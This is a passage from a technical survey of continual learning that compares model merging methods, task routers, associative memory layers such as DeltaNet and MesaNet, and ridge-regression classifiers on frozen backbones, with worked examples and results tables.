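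#### Why merging falls short of joint training

RegMean misses the joint solution mainly because a network's layers depend on one another. Each Gᵢ describes the inputs a layer receives in one of the original models. In the merged model, the layer receives different inputs because the earlier layers have changed too, which is a form of feature drift. *RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) therefore merges the model from the first layer upwards and measures each Gᵢ on inputs that have passed through the layers already merged.

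Eliasof (2026), in *CrossMean*, points out that this corrects only half of the equation. If X̃ᵢ holds the inputs that a layer receives in the merged model, RegMean++ uses X̃ᵢWᵢ as its target. But the original model never received X̃ᵢ, and the output worth reproducing is the one it actually gave, XᵢWᵢ. Minimizing Σ‖X̃ᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖² instead gives

W = (ΣX̃ᵢᵀX̃ᵢ)⁻¹ ΣX̃ᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ,

so the matrix in the second sum now pairs the merged model's inputs with the original model's. CrossMean averages this matrix over three networks: the merged one, the original one and the one halfway between.

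Both studies merged eight versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/32, each trained on a different image classification task. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Nguyen and colleagues | Eliasof |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 90.3 | – |
| Joint training | 88.6 | – |
| CrossMean | – | 84.4 |
| RegMean++ | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| RegMean | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| Plain averaging | 66.3 | 64.3 |

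Joint training scores only 1.7 points below separate models here, and that gap is the loss from task conflict. RegMean scores a further 6.2 points below joint training, and RegMean++ 4.2. The three methods that both studies tested score exactly 2 points lower in Eliasof's tests, so CrossMean would probably come within about 2 points of joint training in the other study's set-up.

When Eliasof merged BERT models for four language tasks, RegMean scored 66.9. Correcting only one side of the equation, by remeasuring the inputs, lowered the score to 64.0, while CrossMean scored 72.0. On images, CrossMean's advantage depended on how much merging changed the layers' inputs. It beat RegMean by 7 to 12.5 points on sets of tasks where the inputs changed a lot. Where they changed little, it gained at most 1.7 points and did slightly worse than RegMean on two of five backbones.

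#### Estimating G from the weights

Model publishers rarely release G, so *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (Hameed, Tam and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the change D in a layer's weights during fine-tuning. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the layer's inputs, so D is a weighted sum of these inputs. DDᵀ is then roughly proportional to G if the cross terms between different examples largely cancel and the size of the gradients does not depend on the inputs. On seven language tasks with the T5-Large model, the paper's method, ACTMat, scored 79.8%, against 74.7% for the next-best data-free method.

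They also merged three versions of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and following instructions, respectively. RegMean and plain averaging both scored 49.4, ACTMat scored 54.2, and TSV, which separates the strongest directions of the weight changes, scored 55.1. The separate models averaged 54.1, so these three skills hardly conflicted. A better estimate of G is unlikely to explain ACTMat's lead over RegMean, since RegMean measures G directly.

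Merging experiments usually avoid the most severe conflicts. Jin and colleagues kept separate heads when they merged models for different tasks, and Hameed and colleagues merged only the image encoder in their vision tests. No average could reconcile tasks A and C, since two models with weights 1 and −1 and equal data merge to 0.

### Separate weights for each task

A model can give different answers to the same input only if it is also given the task. The simplest way to do this is to add a feature t that identifies the task, equal to 1 in A and −1 in C. A weight of 0 on the input and 1 on t then solves both tasks exactly.

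Adding a feature t that identifies the task can only shift all of a task's predictions by the same amount. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, the target is x in A and −x in C, and t is 1 in A and −1 in C. No weights on x and t fit all four cases, but a weight of 1 on the product xt does. Multiplying every feature by an indicator for every task gives each task its own head. This removes conflict in the head, but data from one task can no longer improve predictions on related tasks. With 768 features and 100 tasks, storing a matrix for each task takes about 240 megabytes, though a learner can discard the matrix of any task that will receive no more data and keep only its head.

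A Kalman filter can still share data between related tasks. For instance, if C's solution is always the negative of A's, the filter can use all 100 examples to estimate one number. Peng and Vidal note that a learner can also estimate the relationship between tasks along with the weights.

Kessler and colleagues' agent treats the choice of head as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it tries the different heads and gradually favours the one that earns the most reward. This works even when two tasks look identical, because their rewards differ. In some tests on tasks it had never seen, the agent succeeded up to six times as often as one that relied on replay. A classifier that receives no feedback after release cannot choose a head this way. The agent's heads also share a backbone, which elastic weight consolidation protects only approximately.

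#### A least-squares router

Another option is to train a router, a classifier that guesses the task from the input. *Any-SSR* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Analytic Subspace Routing*) does this for the language model LLaMA-2-7B, with a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, trained for each task. The router averages the features from the model's fourth layer over the whole input, expands them to 10,000 random features and uses ridge regression to predict the task. The model then applies that task's adapter in the later layers.

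They tested the method on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes Chinese stance detection, Python code, science questions and German news.

| Method | Average score, first order | Average score, second order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 47.63 | 45.12 |
| Replay of 1% of old data with SEEKR | 54.99 | 54.69 |
| Any-SSR | 55.69 | 55.69 |
| Joint training | 59.38 | 59.38 |

Any-SSR's backward transfer was zero in both task orders because each adapter stays fixed after its own task and the router identified every task correctly throughout. A router trained by gradient steps lost an average of 21.7 points of accuracy per new task, and some tasks' scores dropped to zero because the model applied the wrong adapter. The comparison slightly favours Any-SSR, which trained for ten passes through the data instead of the benchmark's usual five.

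The 3.7-point gap between Any-SSR and joint training suggests that sharing weights would have helped these tasks more than it hurt them. The router's position is also a compromise. At the second layer, it made some mistakes, and the score fell to 54.79. At the sixth, it made none that affected old tasks, but fewer layers remained for the adapters, and the score was 53.21. On general benchmarks, the model lost 1.26 points, compared with 4.27 for sequential fine-tuning. For this, Tong and colleagues had to train the router on some general questions so it could learn when to use the original model without an adapter.

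This kind of router is itself a least-squares memory, with task numbers as targets, and it has the same limit. TRACE's tasks are easy to tell apart because they differ in language, format and subject. Kessler and colleagues' two tasks contain the same images of two digits, so no router could do better than guess.

### When the old answer is out of date

Sometimes two tasks conflict because the world has changed and the old answer is now wrong. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that aiming for the joint solution amounts to assuming that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones. They judge a learner by its error on the data that come next, averaged over its whole lifetime.

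A learner that trains on all the data so far usually has a head start over one that starts afresh on each task, because the second has to learn everything again. The cost of learning from scratch is called the transient error. But if the tasks conflict, the first learner also settles at a higher error on the current task than the second, and this difference is called instability. The head start is a one-time gain, while the higher error continues for as long as the task lasts, so beyond a critical task duration the old data do more harm than good.

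A similar trade-off appears when a learner estimates a single weight from noisy observations. Suppose that it has N observations from before a change of size δ in the true weight and n from after it, and that the noise has variance σ². The expected squared error in the weight is

(Nδ/(N + n))² + σ²/(N + n) with all the data, and σ²/n with only the new data.

If Nδ² is greater than σ², using all the data is better than starting fresh only while n, the number of new observations, is below Nσ²/(Nδ² − σ²). With 90 old observations and σ = 1, using all the data is better for the first 34 new observations after a change of 0.2, and for the first four after a change of 0.5. After a change from 1 to −1, as between A and C, starting fresh is better from the first observation. For changes below about 0.1, the old data always help.

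Between these extremes, a learner can discount old data with a forgetting factor or use only a window of the most recent tasks. Lanzillota and colleagues found that such a window did better than both extremes when the tasks drifted in a controlled way. To use a window over whole tasks, a least-squares memory has to keep separate sums for each task in the window so that the learner can subtract the oldest.

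Discounting also removes knowledge that is still correct. A forgetting factor shrinks the old data's contribution in every direction, including those where nothing has changed. If no new inputs cover such a direction, its eigenvalue in G eventually falls below λ and the penalty pulls the weights there towards zero. If an old task returns, the learner must relearn it. Lanzillota and colleagues limit their argument to cases where only performance on incoming data matters, and accept the joint solution as the standard where memory matters for other reasons.

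## Associative memories that update as they read

An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored value vector when given its key vector. Each pair acts as a task with one example, where the key k serves as the features, the value v as the target, and the memory W returns kW. Some language models contain hundreds of these matrices and update them with every word they process, so a new pair can damage an old one within a single document.

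### Three ways to store a pair

The simplest rule adds the product of key and value to the matrix:

M ← M + kᵀv.

This is the running sum M from the ridge formula, without G. Researchers call the rule Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. If all keys have length 1, reading the memory with a stored key gives

kᵢM = vᵢ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ, for all j other than i.

The memory returns the right value plus a share of every other stored value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with the queried key. Recall is exact if all keys are perpendicular.

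The delta rule keeps only the current weights and corrects their error on the newest pair:

W ← W + βkᵀ(v − kW).

When keys have length 1 and β = 1, the update is a full step, so the memory then returns the newest value exactly. This update is the same projection that causes forgetting in linear regression, applied to one example at a time.

An exact solver is a least-squares memory, so it keeps both G and M and reads out through the ridge solution.

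Tasks A and B from the earlier examples can serve as key-value pairs, where A has key (1, 0) and value 1, and B has key (0.707, 0.707) and value 0. Addition gives M = (1, 0), which returns 1 for A but 0.707 for B. Full delta steps on A and then B give (0.5, −0.5), which returns 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The exact solution is (1, −1), which returns 1 for A and 0 for B.

Only the delta rule's result depends on the order here. If B comes first, the delta rule ends at (1, 0) and returns 1 for A and 0.707 for B. Addition gives the same matrix in either order, but it still returns the wrong value for B because it ignores the overlap between the keys.

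Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive all three rules from the single problem of finding the function that best maps the keys seen so far to their values. One gradient step of size 1 on the total squared error, starting from zero, gives M. Multiplying that step by the inverse of G gives the exact solution. A gradient step on the newest pair alone gives the delta rule. In their framework, a memory follows from three choices: how much weight each pair gets, what kind of function to fit, and which algorithm fits it.

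### From regression memories to fast weights

These rules are much older than language models. The delta rule dates from Widrow and Hoff's Adaline of 1960. Teuvo Kohonen described an additive memory in 1972 and, with Matti Ruohonen, the least-squares version in 1973. In the 1980s, physicists studied both in Hopfield networks, whose units switch on and off until they settle into a stored pattern. The least-squares version became known there as the pseudo-inverse rule.

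In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that writes to a second set of weights while it processes a sequence. He called these fast weights, in contrast to the slow weights that change only during training. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that linear attention, a less compute-intensive substitute for the attention layers in transformers, is a fast-weight memory with the additive rule. They replaced addition with the delta rule and called the result DeltaNet.

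### How many pairs fit

To return n values exactly, a memory with matrix W must satisfy KW = V, where the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values. This gives n linear equations for the d entries in each column of W. If the keys are linearly independent, which is possible only when n ≤ d, a solution exists for any values. With d + 1 keys, at least one key is a linear combination of the others, and the memory must return the same combination of their values. Storing a different value for that key causes an error in at least one of the other values.

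The example has d = 2, so a third pair is already too many. Let its key be (0, 1) and its value 1. This key equals 1.414 times B's key minus A's key, so a memory that is right about A and B must return 1.414 · 0 − 1 = −1 for it. The exact solver now has

G = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]], M = (1, 1), W = (0.5, 0.5),

and returns 0.5, 0.707 and 0.5. No other matrix has a lower total squared error, so what remains is task conflict.

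| Rule | Keeps | Two pairs (should be 1, 0) | Three pairs (should be 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | M | 1, 0.707 | 1, 1.414, 1 |
| Full delta steps | W | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1.061, 1 |
| Exact solver | G and M | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.707, 0.5 |
| Softmax attention | every pair | 0.997, 0.003 | 0.997, 0.006, 0.997 |

The last row shows a standard transformer attention layer. It keeps every key and value instead of storing a matrix, and returns a weighted average of the values. Each value's weight is proportional to the exponential of the match between its key and the query. The figures are for a layer that multiplies the matches by 20 before taking exponentials. With a large enough multiplier, the output can be as close as desired to the right value for any number of distinct keys of equal length.

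Testing the matrix memories with random keys shows how they fill up. The keys have length 1 and random directions, and the values have mean 0 and variance 1, so a memory that always returned 0 would have a mean squared error of 1.

- Addition has an error of (n − 1)/d on every pair. With d = 64, this is 0.23 for 16 pairs and 0.98 for 64.
- Full delta steps, in a long stream of pairs, give an error of 2 − 2(1 − 1/d)ʲ on a pair that j others have followed. The newest pair is exact, but with d = 64 a pair is worse than useless after about 44 more.
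- The exact solver has no error up to n = d. Beyond that its error is 1 − d/n, or 0.5 for 128 pairs with d = 64.

The delta rule can also reach the exact solution for up to d independent pairs, but only if the pairs are repeated. Hopfield networks have similar limits. With N units, the additive rule stores about 0.14N random patterns with few errors, while the pseudo-inverse rule can store up to N independent ones.

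A language model's memory can often be useful without returning a value exactly, as long as the right word scores higher than any other. Wang and colleagues tested this with a single memory layer that had 64-dimensional keys. The layer read a sequence of cue and response words, then had to supply the response to an earlier cue. With 64 different pairs, addition solved the task at every sequence length, because training could make the keys nearly perpendicular. With 128 pairs, training could no longer do this, but the exact solver still answered correctly at every length. Recall in this test depended on the number of different pairs, since repeating a pair adds nothing new to store.

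Expanding the keys into more features, as the random layer in ACIL does for images, raises the limit so that it equals the number of expanded features. The matrices also grow with that number.

### Memory inside a language model

A sequence model reads text as tokens. At each token, a memory layer multiplies the token's features by slow weights to get a key, a value and a query. It writes the key and value to memory, then reads from memory with the query. A layer usually has several such memories in parallel, called heads.

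Most recent versions also compute two gates from the token, both between 0 and 1. The input gate β sets how strongly to write the new pair, and the decay gate γ sets how much of the old memory to keep. The table gives the updates for one head after t tokens, where each key and value has d numbers. Work is the number of multiplications, up to a constant factor, and s is the number of steps MesaNet's solver takes.

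| Layer | Update | Read | Numbers stored | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | M ← γM + βkᵀv | qM | d² | d² |
| DeltaNet | W ← W + βkᵀ(v − kW) | qW | d² | d² |
| Gated DeltaNet | W ← γW, then as DeltaNet | qW | d² | d² |
| MesaNet | G ← γG + βkᵀk, M ← γM + βkᵀv | q(G + Λ)⁻¹M | 2d² | s·d² |
| Softmax attention | append k and v | weighted average of values | 2dt | dt |

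With d = 128, MesaNet stores 32,768 numbers per head however long the text is. Softmax attention exceeds this after 128 tokens and stores 16 times as much after 2,048. This saving is the main reason for using matrix memories.

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh added the decay gate to DeltaNet in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). They report that the gated model associates keys with values better than Mamba-2, which combines additive updates with a decay gate, and clears its memory more flexibly than DeltaNet. Wang and colleagues show that, once the values are rescaled, the gated rule is a gradient step on the sum of the newest pair's error and a penalty on the size of the memory.

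### MesaNet and the cost of an exact answer

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a language model whose layers approximate the ridge solution at every token. An earlier version of the layer used recursive least squares, which is efficient for reading one token at a time. But it is slow to train, because it computes a sequence's outputs one after another, and modern chips are fast only when they can compute many at once.

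Addition suits such chips because a program can split the sequence into chunks, pass M from one chunk to the next, and handle all tokens within a chunk through a few large matrix multiplications. Similar methods exist for the delta rule. Recursive least squares, however, computes each token's inverse matrix from the previous one, and von Oswald and colleagues know of no way to do this in parallel. Forming G separately for every token would avoid this dependence, but for 2,048 tokens and d = 128 it would produce about 34 million numbers per head.

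MesaNet never computes W or an inverse. It solves for one corrected query,

q* = q(G + Λ)⁻¹,

and then reads q*M, as linear attention would. In the example with negligible penalty, the query (1, 0) becomes (1, −1) and the query (0.707, 0.707) becomes (0, 1.414). Reading M = (1, 0) with these gives 1 and 0, the exact answers.

The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in steps. Each step needs only one product of a vector p with G, and

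pG = Σ (p · kᵢ) kᵢ

has the same form as a read from an additive memory, with keys in place of values. The program can therefore reuse the fast chunked method for linear attention in every step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps per token. When they let the solver stop as soon as its error was small enough, it needed about nine on average, with no loss of quality.

By a rough count, 30 steps with d = 128 take as many multiplications per token as softmax attention over about 2,000 earlier tokens. In practice, MesaNet generated text about as fast as Gated DeltaNet, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

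MesaNet's answer is inexact even if the solver runs to the end, because the matrix Λ holds a separate learned penalty for each key dimension. Von Oswald and colleagues set a minimum of 0.25 for every penalty to keep the equations easy to solve. With a penalty of 0.25 in each dimension, the example returns 0.71 and 0.17 instead of 1 and 0. A single stored pair returns at most 80% of its value before the layer rescales its output.

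### Recall compared with softmax attention

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the rules by putting each one into the same network, training it on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and tuning the learning rate separately for each rule. The table gives average perplexity on six text collections (lower is better) and average accuracy on six tests of finding information in a given text.

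| Layer | Perplexity, 1B parameters | Recall (%), 400M | Recall (%), 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 14.03 | 36.50 | 39.64 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 35.19 | 40.46 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 35.96 | 39.54 |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 39.30 | 41.79 |
| Softmax attention, last 1,024 tokens | 13.97 | 38.21 | 40.84 |
| Softmax attention, all tokens | 13.79 | 49.95 | 52.27 |

Solving for all pairs together improves recall. MesaNet has the best recall of the matrix memories at both model sizes, while the ranking of the other three differs between sizes. But MesaNet closes only about a fifth of the gap between the best of those three and full softmax attention in the smaller model, and about a ninth in the larger one.

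Limited capacity is a likely reason. A head can store 128 independent keys exactly, and a text of 2,048 tokens has 16 times as many keys. The 1-billion-parameter model's 336 heads can store different things, but none can store everything. Von Oswald and colleagues add that a fixed-size memory has to select what to keep before the question arrives. Softmax attention can still access the whole text when the question comes at the end.

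MesaNet and softmax attention have equal perplexities overall, but MesaNet predicts better for roughly the first 500 tokens of a text and softmax attention predicts better after that. Perplexity is also a weak test of long memory. On texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, MesaNet's perplexity averaged 11.67 over four collections, while attention restricted to the last 1,024 tokens was only slightly worse at 11.98. The full-attention model's perplexity rose to 60.5, which shows that it could not handle texts longer than those it was trained on, even though it still stored every key-value pair.

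The exact approach can beat softmax attention on small artificial tasks, where there is less to store. On a recall test whose keys and values may each span several tokens, a two-layer MesaNet scored 58.5%, compared with 55.5% for DeltaNet and 48.6% for a transformer. All the matrix memories in the table scored 100% on a simpler recall test.

### Forgetting on purpose

A memory that weights all pairs equally gives the joint solution for the whole text so far, which is a poor target for language. The earlier version of MesaNet's layer could not be trained with decay gates, which give older pairs less weight. At 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher than the new version's, and it trained ten times more slowly. Among DeltaNet models with 1 billion parameters, adding a decay gate lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 13.87 but did not improve recall.

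When a text changes topic, the same key can need a new value, as when a pronoun comes to refer to someone else. Wang and colleagues simulated such a change with a 256-step series whose inputs began to behave differently after the first quarter. The error of recursive least squares without decay stayed high for the rest of the series because the method could not discount the early data. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys no longer resembled the new queries.

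In an additive memory, a decay gate that multiplies M by 0.5 halves every stored answer. In an exact solver, the gate multiplies G and M by the same factor, which cancels out except for the penalty λ. With λ = 0.01, a single pair at half weight still returns 0.98 of its value. An old pair in an exact solver therefore fades mainly when newer pairs contradict it or when its weight falls to around λ.

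Decay also makes recursive least squares unstable. The method divides its inverse matrix by γ at every token, so entries along directions without new keys keep growing. With γ = 0.9, they are about 38,000 times larger after 100 tokens. The penalty also fades, because it is added only at the start. MesaNet avoids both problems by adding the full penalty again at every read.

It still needs some forced forgetting. Long runs of identical tokens, such as the blanks in computer code, repeatedly add the same product to G and make the equations hard to solve. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore capped γ at 0.9975 for tokens written at full strength, giving an effective memory of about 400 such tokens. Below this cap, training sets how much each head forgets. In nearly every layer, one or two heads need more solver steps as the text gets longer, and these heads often hardly forget.

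### Fast Weight Attention

A 2026 proposal keeps the cheap delta rule but changes what it stores and how far it moves. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, pair each token's value with the key of the token before it, so the memory learns to predict what comes next. Writing x for that previous key, their basic rule, Falcon-1, is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηxᵀ(v − xW), with η = β/(‖x‖² + λ).

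Dividing by the squared length of the key keeps the step stable for keys of any size. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the update is exactly a full delta step. The λ term shrinks the whole memory, acting as a decay gate. Like DeltaNet, Falcon-1 stores d² numbers and takes on the order of d² operations per token.

Other versions drop the error correction. Falcon-1A adds the new pair directly, and Falcon-3A adds the average of a window of recent pairs. Falcon-3 applies the error correction to such a window, which amounts to rehearsing the last few pairs at every step.

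Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 to 130 million parameters on about 49 billion tokens. They also trained models to add numbers of up to 32 digits and tested them on numbers of 33 to 48 digits, supplying the correct earlier digits of each answer. The eight benchmarks in the table test general knowledge and reasoning without giving the models worked examples.

| Model | Perplexity, training source | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Eight benchmarks (%) | Longer additions (%) |
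|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 17.38 | 33.25 | 48.16 | 65.8 |
| DeltaNet | 17.84 | 34.19 | 48.88 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 17.32 | 30.99 | 48.78 | – |
| Falcon-1A, additive | 17.40 | 34.02 | 48.95 | 85.9 |
| Falcon-1, delta rule | 17.10 | 33.00 | 49.18 | 68.8 |

Falcon-1 has the lowest perplexity on held-out text from the training source, but Gated DeltaNet is clearly better on Wikipedia. The benchmark averages are within about one point of each other. With one worked example per question, softmax attention slightly outscores Falcon-1, 49.67% to 49.54%.

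The addition results do not favour error correction. Falcon-3A did best at 87.2%. RetNet, an older additive model with decay, reached 82.9% without the new pairing, while Falcon-1 scored only three points above softmax attention. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments do not measure recall of stored pairs, so they do not show whether the new rule reduces interference between those pairs.

Pairing a value with the previous key is also close to existing practice. Wang and colleagues used the same pairing in their recall test, with a short convolution, a small filter that mixes neighbouring tokens. The versions of DeltaNet and MesaNet that von Oswald and colleagues trained include such filters and can learn this pairing themselves.

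### A memory for one context

Zhang and colleagues describe reading a long text as a continual-learning problem because the model has to take in new evidence without catastrophic interference. The mathematics is the same, but the memory normally starts empty for each text and lasts only while that text is in context. Avoiding interference in this memory therefore does not show that a model's permanent weights can be updated safely.

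Avoiding interference is easier within a single context for several reasons. The slow weights that compute keys and values stay fixed while the model reads. They were also trained on billions of tokens with gradients passing through the memory's updates, so the network could learn to produce keys that interfere little and gates that discard what it will not need. Any damage from a bad write lasts only until the context ends.

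Permanent weights have none of these protections. A change to them affects every later conversation, and further training can alter the features that earlier keys depended on. They must also store far more associations than one text contains, so a decay gate that helps when a text changes topic could erase knowledge other users still need.

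## Closed-form classifiers on frozen networks

Freezing an image classifier's backbone can protect it from interference, much as fixed slow weights protect a memory layer while a model reads. A ridge regression head on the frozen features then loses nothing to the order in which tasks arrive, however many there are. Researchers have tested such classifiers mainly in the class-incremental setting, where gradient training causes the most forgetting.

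### The standard design

Most of these classifiers follow the same steps:

1. Train a backbone with backpropagation, either on a large general dataset or on the first task.
2. Freeze the backbone.
3. Optionally, multiply the features by a fixed random matrix R with many more columns than rows, and set negative results to zero. An input then has the features max(0, xR).
4. For each new task, pass every image through the network once and update G and M. A new class adds a column to M.
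5. Solve for the ridge head W, and assign a test image to the class with the highest score in xW.

The random expansion helps only because it sets negative results to zero. Without that step, the new features would be weighted sums of the old ones, so a linear head could compute nothing more from them than from the old features.

A simpler classifier uses only M, where each column is the sum of one class's feature vectors. It divides each column by the number of images in that class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Its result does not depend on the order of the data either. The ridge head also uses G, which corrects for features that vary together.

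### From ACIL to LoRanPAC

The phrase "absolute memorization" comes from ACIL, the method that began this line of work in 2022. In one test, Zhuang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and froze it. They expanded its 64 features to 8,000 and added the other 50 classes in 5 to 50 phases. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all classes seen so far, averaged over the phases. The two replay methods keep 20 images of each old class.

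| Method | 5 phases | 10 phases | 25 phases | 50 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIL | 66.30 | 66.07 | 65.95 | 66.01 |
| PODNet with AANets and RMM (replay) | 68.36 | 66.67 | 64.12 | – |
| PODNet (replay) | 64.83 | 63.19 | 60.72 | 57.98 |
| Learning without Forgetting (no stored images) | 49.59 | 46.98 | 45.51 | – |

ACIL's score barely changes with the number of phases, while the other methods get worse as phases are added, so ACIL trails the best replay method at 5 phases but leads at 25. The same happened on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where ACIL scored 65.34% against 67.73% at 5 phases and 64.63% against 63.08% at 25. On a 100-class subset, it was still slightly behind at 25 phases. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the small variations in ACIL's score to rounding. But the score is also an average over intermediate stages that differ with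 the number of phases, so it could vary a little even with exact arithmetic.

Much of this performance comes from the random expansion. Without it, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.30% to 52.99%. The expansion also makes G large. With 8,000 features, G has 64 million entries, about ten times as many numbers as 20 stored CIFAR-100 images per class would take. For larger images, G takes less storage than the images would. On ImageNet, ACIL used 15,000 features, so G had 225 million entries, while 20 images per class would take about 3 billion numbers.

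The next step was to replace the small network with a large pretrained one. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, started from classifiers based on class averages and arrived at the same kind of ridge head. Sezer notes that they did so independently of ACIL, and that RanPAC adds up the sums and then solves the equation instead of updating an inverse recursively. Compared with earlier methods for the same pretrained vision transformer, RanPAC cut the final error by a relative 20% to 62% on seven class-incremental benchmarks. RanPAC can also train a small set of extra weights in the backbone on the first task before freezing the whole backbone. With this step, its accuracy on some datasets approached that of joint training.

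ACIL's update assumes that each phase contains only new classes, but in practice old classes often reappear. A learner that keeps M can handle this by adding new images of an old class to that class's column. *GACL* (2024) derives the matching recursive update, which adds P_newXᵀȲ to the old columns of W, where Ȳ holds the labels of the classes that reappear. Its main tests had five tasks, in which half of the classes each belonged to one task and the others could reappear. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last task.

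| Method | Images stored | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0 | 70.31 | 42.22 | 62.68 |
| Streaming linear discriminant analysis | 0 | 61.79 | 39.02 | 53.13 |
| MVP-R (learned prompts and replay) | 2,000 | 64.30 | 42.05 | 51.12 |
| Experience replay | 2,000 | 55.60 | 32.09 | 41.10 |

When the experimenters changed how the CIFAR-100 classes were spread over the tasks, GACL's final accuracy stayed between 69.90% and 70.31%, while that of MVP-R with 500 stored images varied between 53.14% and 60.54%. Although GACL matches the joint ridge solution at every stage, it was not always the most accurate method during training. When every class could reappear, its accuracy averaged over the whole run was 50.0%, compared with 55.5% for streaming discriminant analysis, but GACL finished 2.5 points ahead.

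LoRanPAC, also from 2024, increased the number of random features to 100,000 and discarded the weakest directions to keep the computation numerically stable. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of features. LoRanPAC beat RanPAC by a significant margin when classes arrived one at a time, a setting with hundreds of tasks.

Later work has mostly kept the ridge solution and changed other parts of the method. *GACL* describes related methods that replace the random features with a Gaussian kernel when there are few examples, or add a second linear classifier that learns what the first one missed. Sezer's account of the field up to October 2026 also includes corrections for rare classes and methods for recognizing inputs that belong to no known class.

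### A test on DINOv2 features

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, November 2026) compared a recursive ridge head with two alternatives on the same frozen network, DINOv2-Base, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The classifier began with 20 ImageNet classes and grew to 50 in four stages. The table shows percentage accuracy on all classes seen so far.

| Method | 20 classes | 30 classes | 40 classes | 50 classes |
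|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive ridge head | 98.17 | 98.22 | 96.58 | 96.40 |
| Class averages | 98.50 | 98.67 | 97.08 | 97.00 |
| Sequential gradient training of the head | 98.50 | 98.00 | 94.00 | 91.00 |

Gradient training lost 7.5 points, while the two methods unaffected by training order lost 1.5 and 1.8. Training order therefore probably caused about 6 points of the loss under gradient training, although a head trained jointly by gradient steps might have lost a different amount. Gradient training also took 90 times as much computation as the ridge head, which needed only one pass through the images.

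The ridge head did no better than class averages, so G brought no visible benefit here. The final gap was 0.6 points, which is 9 images out of 1,500 if the test set had 30 images per class, as the percentages suggest. That is too few to rank the two methods. One likely reason G didn't help is the small training set. The computation figures imply 1,250 images, or 25 per class, which is not many for estimating how 768 features vary together.

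### How much credit belongs to the backbone

In the DINOv2 test, the high accuracy comes mostly from the backbone. Its features separate the classes so well that a plain average for each class is enough to classify the images. Even sequential gradient training reached 91% on 50 classes of photographs when only the head could change. In the class-incremental comparison of 2022, sequential gradient training left a network with 19.89% accuracy on ten handwritten digits.

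The head matters more when the features fit the task less well. McDonnell and colleagues studied ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. On features from a transformer pretrained on ordinary ImageNet images, the class averages were highly correlated, so an image looked similar to many of them. Multiplying by the inverse of G removed most of this correlation and raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%. Adding 2,000 random features raised the closed-form head's accuracy further, above that of a linear head trained by gradient steps on all the classes together.

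The backbone also affects accuracy. With the same ridge head on Tiny-ImageNet, Sezer measured a final accuracy of 66.75% on features from a vision transformer and 72.65% on features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

Some of this accuracy may come from classes that the backbone already learned during pretraining. *GACL* removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before pretraining its backbone because they overlapped with classes in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Without this step, the backbone may already have been trained on thousands of labelled images of a supposedly new class.

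### Why accuracy falls when nothing is forgotten

In Sezer's experiment on CIFAR-100, the ridge head classified 94.8% of test images correctly after the first ten classes and 68.6% after all hundred. Average forgetting, as usually measured, was 9.5 points. The head matched the joint ridge solution at every stage, so none of this loss came from learning the classes in sequence.

More classes mean more ways to be wrong, and an image that beats nine competitors may lose to one of ninety-nine. A linear head can also lose an old class entirely because of where a new one lies. Suppose that images have a single feature x and the head also has a constant term. Class P lies at x = −1 and class Q at x = 0. With negligible penalty, the scores are −x for P and 1 + x for Q, and both classes come out right. Now class R arrives at x = 1, with as many images as the others. The joint solution gives the scores

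P: ⅓ − x/2, Q: ⅓, R: ⅓ + x/2.

Q's score now ties with the others at x = 0 and is never the highest anywhere else. If Q's images scatter slightly around 0, the head gets nearly all of them wrong, although G and M still contain everything they should. Assigning each image to the nearest class average would still classify all three classes correctly, because Q's images remain closest to Q's average. Adding x² as a second feature would also work, because the head could then give Q the score 1 − x². A random expansion supplies such curved features.

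ACIL's results show the same effect on real images. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the first 50 classes fell by 9.0 to 9.7 points as the other 50 were added, whether in 5 phases or in 50. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a network trained jointly on all 100 classes would also do worse on the first 50 than one trained only on those.

This score also leaves out poor accuracy on later classes, which lowers the average but does not count as forgetting. ACIL's backbone learned its features from the first 50 classes, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a "somewhat obsolete feature extractor" for the rest. They also accept that ACIL is less powerful than joint training with backpropagation, which can adapt every layer to every class.

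### What no head can fit

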